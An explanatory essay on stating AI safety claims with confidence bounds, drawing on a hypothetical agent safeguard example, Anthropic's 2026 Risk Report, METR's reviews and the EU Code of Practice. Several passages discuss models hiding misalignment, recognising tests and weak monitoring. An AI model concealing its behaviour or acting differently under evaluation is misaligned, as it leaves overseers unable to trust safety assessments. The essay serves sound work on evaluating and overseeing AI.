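> The limit on the probability of serious harm in one deployment is 1%. The best estimate is 0.1%, and with at least 95% confidence the probability is at most 0.8% if the assumptions below hold. The result applies to the current version of the agent, with its current permissions, on the kinds of task in the test data. The agent met 10 hazards in 10,000 steps, and the safeguard missed 2 of 200 staged hazards. The ranges for both rates are exact binomial intervals, rounded outward. The developer planned at most two batches of staged hazards and widened the range to allow for this. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance variation in these counts. With both rates at the top of their ranges, the claim would fail if deployments averaged more than 126 steps, if more than 1.1% of blocked attempts led to a successful one, or if more than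 1 step in 48,000 caused harm without a hazard. With only the hazard rate at the top of its range, the claim would fail if the safeguard missed more than 5% of real hazards. The counts do not show that harm without a hazard is this rare. The claim relies on the permission system for that, and the evidence is in a separate part of the safety case. The records of the 10 hazards contain no second attempts, but 10 is too few to rule out rare ones. The developer will monitor all these quantities and withdraw the claim if any of them passes the value at which the claim would fail, if the agent is retrained, or if customers use it for new kinds of task.

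This is longer than "0.1%", but an outsider can check the arithmetic, dispute a particular assumption and see what would change the answer. The decision-maker can also see that more staged hazards would no longer help much, and that the permission system is the next thing to test.

### A published risk report and its reviewers

Real AI safety arguments rarely have counts like these. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* states its main conclusions about misalignment in words. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The report calls it "unlikely" that the models have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It says that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Its limitations section covers the possibilities that models are better at hiding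 and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities change suddenly as models grow.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how these claims fit together. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that is limited to certain contexts. Each part is the product of three factors, most of which have a rating such as "low" or "somewhat low". According to the post, one of the factors for pervasive misalignment has no rating.

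According to the post, the most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Many of the other claims rely on the lack of observed misalignment, which is evidence of little misalignment only if models cannot hide it. If the claim about covert capabilities is false, several low ratings become unreliable together. A list of breaking points for this argument would start with how well a model would have to hide its behaviour before the other ratings became unreliable.

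METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

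So the reviewers accepted the claim but had much less confidence in the argument for it. The difference matters because the reason the risk is low affects how long it will stay low. If models lack the ability to do great harm, the risk may rise with the next model, but if safeguards are keeping it low, it may stay low for longer. A list of assumptions and breaking points would distinguish these cases, which a rating of "low" does not.

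Doubt about the assessment methods affects how much the report should change anyone's mind. As Barrett and colleagues explain, a high final confidence may reflect a high starting confidence, so the weight of evidence depends on how far it moves the reader. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a risk is low, and an assessment then rates it low. If the method gives that rating to 95% of low risks and 10% of high ones, the reader should become 97% sure. If it gives that rating to 60% of high risks instead of 10%, the reader should become only 86% sure.

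Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### An estimate close to a threshold

Another part of Anthropic's report shows the problem with a point estimate close to a limit. Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress before AI assistance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

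METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

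According to Brinsa, METR then made its own estimate that scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only error in the models' scores. Changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moved the estimate to values between 1.1 and 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The uncertainty from this assumption, which the published interval leaves out, is therefore at least as large as the uncertainty it includes.

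This estimate measures how fast the models improved for any reason, not only because of AI assistance, so it does not directly show whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. But both sets of figures include values above and below 2, which a decision-maker who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" would not know.

### Safety margins in the EU code

Official rules can require an allowance for uncertainty but not an interval. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is an example. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its safety and security chapter requires companies that sign the code to use defined risk tiers with built-in safety margins to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and to act at once if it is not.

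A margin can make up for uncertainty only if it is large enough given the available evidence. Suppose the developer in the running example divides the 1% limit by a margin of five and compares the point estimate with the result, 0.2%. The estimate of 0.1% passes after the first 100 staged hazards, although the upper bound is then about 12 times the estimate. It would also pass after 10,000 staged hazards with 100 misses, when the developer would know far more. Since a fixed margin is the same however much data there is, developers should explain how they chose its size. One way to justify the size is to use an upper confidence bound, which gives a larger margin when data are scarce.

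### Wide ranges, chosen ranges and false precision

A wide range can still guide a decision. With a limit of 1%, the developer could see from a range of 0.0008% to 1.2% that one more batch of tests might be enough. Some ranges are too wide to help, however. In the cyber models, the high estimate of damage from ransomware can be 100 or 200 times the low one, and a few more tests will not change that. Reporting only the middle of such a range would hide the problem. When a range is this wide, the decision-maker can choose a deployment whose safety depends less on the unknown number, for example by reducing the agent's permissions.

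An organisation should also decide in advance what happens when the range includes the limit. Counting these cases as failures will block some safe deployments, but counting them as passes rewards developers for collecting little evidence. For serious harms, it is better to count them as failures, because this gives developers who believe their system is safe a reason to test more and narrow the range.

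Developers can also choose ranges that suit them. In the running example, whether the first batch of tests passes depends only on rounding, and the developer could justify either choice. Stating the method before testing removes some of this freedom. Publishing the counts lets others repeat the calculation with their own ranges.

Companies often have reasons not to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The reason may be a good one, but readers then have to trust METR on the judgements that are hardest to make.

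In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that this kind of trust is a poor basis for safety standards. Cotra considers companies' current claims about losing control of AI too imprecise to verify or disprove, and thinks it is more urgent to produce concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. On this view, a detailed safety case for loss of control is premature because the evidence it needs does not exist yet. This is a fair criticism of any case that puts a precise number on such a risk, but it applies less to narrow deployments like the running example, where a developer can count the relevant events.

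The remaining worry is that a figure such as 99.3% suggests more precision than anyone can justify, and that a busy reader may remember the number and forget the assumptions. Using words instead does not remove the problem, because readers can interpret them differently. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to leave a 20% chance of harm, while another reads the same phrases as 10% and 45%. Multiplying gives an overall risk of 0.2% for the first reader and 4.5% for the second, and neither can tell from the wording that they disagree.

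Developers can reduce false precision by rounding results to one significant figure and by not inventing probabilities for doubts they cannot measure. The developer in the running example has no good estimate of how often the agent causes harm without a hazard. The formula still shows that the claim fails if this happens in more than 1 step in 48,000, and a reviewer can judge whether the permission system is good enough to prevent that.
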